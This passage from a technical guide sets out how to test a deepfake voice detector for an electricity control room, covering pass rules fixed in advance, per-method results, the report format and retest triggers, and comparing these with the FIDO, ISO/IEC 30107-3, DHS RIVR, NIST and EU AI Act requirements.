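| All three | 480 of 1,200 (40%) |

An attacker who can choose a synthesis method will choose method C, so the report should give the result for each method as well as the average. The detector catches 98% of clips made with known methods, so its main weakness is new kinds of synthesis, not small perturbations. Training on more methods may help more than training on perturbed clips.

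Even if the detector had caught nearly everything from all three sealed methods, that would be weak evidence that it can detect new ones. A detector that fails on half of all new methods still has a one-in-eight chance of passing three. Three passes out of three would put the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of new methods it detects at only 37%, and the true share could be lower because the three are not a random sample of future methods.

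### A pass rule fixed in advance

The limits in a pass rule should depend on what happens after a miss. In this control room, operators must ring back to confirm every switching instruction, but in drills they skip this step about one time in 50. The company wants operators to act on no more than one in 100 forged instructions, so the detector has to stop at least half of them. This assumes that operators are no more likely to skip the step when the voice is convincing, which the company should test in its next drill.

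| Requirement | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Upper end of the interval at most 1.5% | 1.3% | Pass |
| Detection without an attack | Lower end at least 95% | 96% | Pass |
| Detection when any attack counts | Lower end at least 50% | 49% | Fail |
| Detection on each sealed method | Lower end at least 50% | Two methods far below | Fail |

The detector must meet every requirement, so a good result in one row can't make up for a bad one in another. The families don't need separate limits because the combined rate is never higher than the lowest rate for any single family.

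The detector caught 220 of the 400 tasks (55%), but it needed 223 to pass the third requirement because the rule uses the lower end of the interval. A near miss like this tempts people to rerun the attacks with new random numbers or decide afterwards that 55% is good enough, and signing the rule in advance prevents both.

Borderline detectors will often fail a rule like this. A detector with a true combined rate of 60% has about a 94% chance of meeting the third requirement, but at 55% the chance is only about 40%. The developers should therefore aim well above the limit, or the company should pay for more speakers.

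### A one-page report

The report should fit on one page so that the people who decide whether to use the detector will read it. The completed version for this case would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Product name, version and checksum |
| Tester and dates | Laboratory; date of the signed plan; dates of the test |
| Use | Screening calls to one control room, about 1,000 a day |
| Operating point | Threshold set for 1% false positives; 1.1% measured on 9,500 new calls |
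| Attacker | 40 phone numbers, 30 days, two minutes of the victim's speech; added sound at least 20 dB weaker than the speech |
| Sample | 400 tasks from 200 speakers, worth about 308 independent ones |
| Detection without an attack | 98%; with random noise, 97% |
| Detection under attack | White-box 61% (60% after correction), transfer 84%, query 79%, generator 72% |
| Detection when any attack counts | 55% (49% to 61%); without white-box, 65% |
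| Sealed methods | 82%, 31% and 7% |
| Rotated methods | Lowest and highest rate, with the methods named; full table attached |
| Validity check | Three listeners per clip; share of escaped clips rejected |
| Verdict | Fail: any-attack limit and sealed-method limit |
| Not tested | Live voice conversion during a conversation; languages other than English |
| Expiry | 12 months after the test, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

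The attachments should include the result for every task under every family, so that another tester can recalculate the combined rate or add a fifth attack.

### When to test again

A retest may cover only the part that a change affects, provided that the tester can say why the rest still holds.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, retrained parameters or new preprocessing | Everything, with attacks adapted to the new detector and new sealed methods |
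| New phone codec or switchboard | Everything, because the detector receives a different signal |
| New threshold only | Controls and the query attack; rescore the saved clips from the other families and the sealed methods |
| Different blocking rule or daily call limit | The query attack |
| New public speech network similar to the detector's | The transfer and generator attacks |
| New synthesis method in public use | That method, unaltered, and the generator attack if the method can be tuned |
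| Leak of the detector's parameters | Nothing at first; the white-box and combined results now describe a real attacker |
| 12 months without any of these | Controls, the generator attack and new sealed methods |

Rescoring after a threshold change works only if the white-box attack continued to the lowest score it could find. Otherwise the tester has to run the attack again.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, has similar rules for face, fingerprint and voice recognition. It requires a new certification after any hardware change that affects performance, and after any software change if the sensor has also changed (FIDO Alliance, 2024). If only the software changes, a laboratory can sometimes reuse its earlier test data, but not if it has given them to the vendor. Certificates for remote face verification expire after three years, which is a long time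 for a voice detector when new cloning methods appear every few months.

Small updates can also add up. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Certification Maintenance and Updates*, reviewers may treat several minor changes in one update as a major change. The electricity company should compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not with the one before it.

### How certification and government tests compare

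ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a biometric system detects fakes, such as a mask held up to a camera or a recording played to a microphone. It groups fakes into "species", each made by a common production method. Its equivalents of the miss rate and the false-positive rate are, respectively, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Testers calculate the miss rate for each species and report the highest. Under this approach, the headline result for the sealed methods would be 7% detection, not 40%.

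The 2023 revision also added a measure that combines both kinds of error at one threshold, according to ID R&D, a company that sells voice and face checks. A combined measure discourages vendors from improving one rate by worsening the other, but a control room still needs the two rates separately because a missed fake does far more harm than an unnecessary return call.

In the voice plan, a species corresponds to a synthesis method, not an attack family. Testing by species measures how often each kind of fake succeeds unmodified. It doesn't include a search for small changes that would help the fake succeed, so a system can do well on every species and still fail a white-box or query attack.

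#### FIDO certification

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set pass rules in advance and keep the threshold fixed during the test. A laboratory tries 14 species (types) of attack, and none may succeed more than 15% of the time at the lower certification levels or 7% at the higher ones. Remote face verification has to meet the 7% limit for each species and also keep successes below 4% of all attack attempts, so a system that let through just under 7% of the attacks from every species would fail.

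Each species test uses only 15 subjects. If attempts involving the same subject have a correlation of 0.3, the test gives at most as much information as 50 independent attempts, however often each subject takes part. If three of 50 independent attempts succeed, the measured rate is 6%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends to almost 17%. FIDO applies the species limits to the measured rate itself, although for ordinary recognition errors it compares the upper end of an 80% confidence interval with the limit.

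FIDO also recommends that laboratories turn off limits on repeated attempts during the test. This measures the detector on its own, but testers then have to calculate the success rate for an attacker who can try more than once. Face-verification products may allow up to five attempts, and five independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, give a 30% chance of at least one success.

The rules treat injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a fake into the data stream instead of presenting it to the sensor, separately from other attacks. Vendors of face-verification systems have to document their protection against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents. That would not be enough for the control room, because a caller can feed a cloned voice straight into a phone call. The voice plan therefore applies every attack to the digital audio. Version 5.0 of the FIDO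 requirements raises the number of subjects for the higher level of face verification and lowers the limits on false acceptances and false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026).

#### Government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tests commercial products that check identity documents and faces online. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that RIVR also sets its limits in advance. Of 12 systems that check a face without asking the user to do anything, eight met the limit on false alarms but only one met the limit on missed attacks. A buyer who tested these systems only on genuine users would have found most of them satisfactory.

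RIVR reports results for the worst combination of device and type of attack. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* says that, by this measure, several of the 12 systems accepted at least 80% of the fakes and one accepted all of them. The voice plan could also report results for the worst combination of phone network and synthesis method, but it would need more clips. Spreading 400 tasks over nine methods leaves about 44 per method, and dividing those among three networks would leave about 15 per combination.

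The 2026 rally adds a category for deepfakes, including those in video calls. From November, DHS plans to collect examples of real deepfake attacks from outside organisations to make its test data harder. An electricity company could likewise ask other utilities for recordings of fraudulent calls and keep them as a sealed set. According to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, DHS also plans recurring tests and will name the vendors in the next round. The vendors were anonymous in the 2025 results.

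When NIST tests face systems that detect fakes, it publishes a separate table for each type of attack, with one of the two error rates fixed at 1%, according to Paravision's *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection PAD*. It doesn't produce an overall ranking. NIST also has binding rules for organisations that verify identities remotely for US federal services. Since July 2025, these rules have required the organisations to test automated forgery detectors on genuine and manipulated media and to establish both error rates, Biometric Update reports. The rules would not cover calls to a control room.

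#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples where appropriate. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum detection rate, attack budget or sample size, so a company has to justify its own choices. One way to do that is with a signed plan that includes a threat model and a pass rule.

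These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

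The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but the voice detector may not be one. The act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A detector that only screens out impostors could fall under that exclusion, while one that also decides which emergency calls reach an operator might not. The company should get legal advice on this before it signs the test plan, because the answer affects which documents it has to keep.
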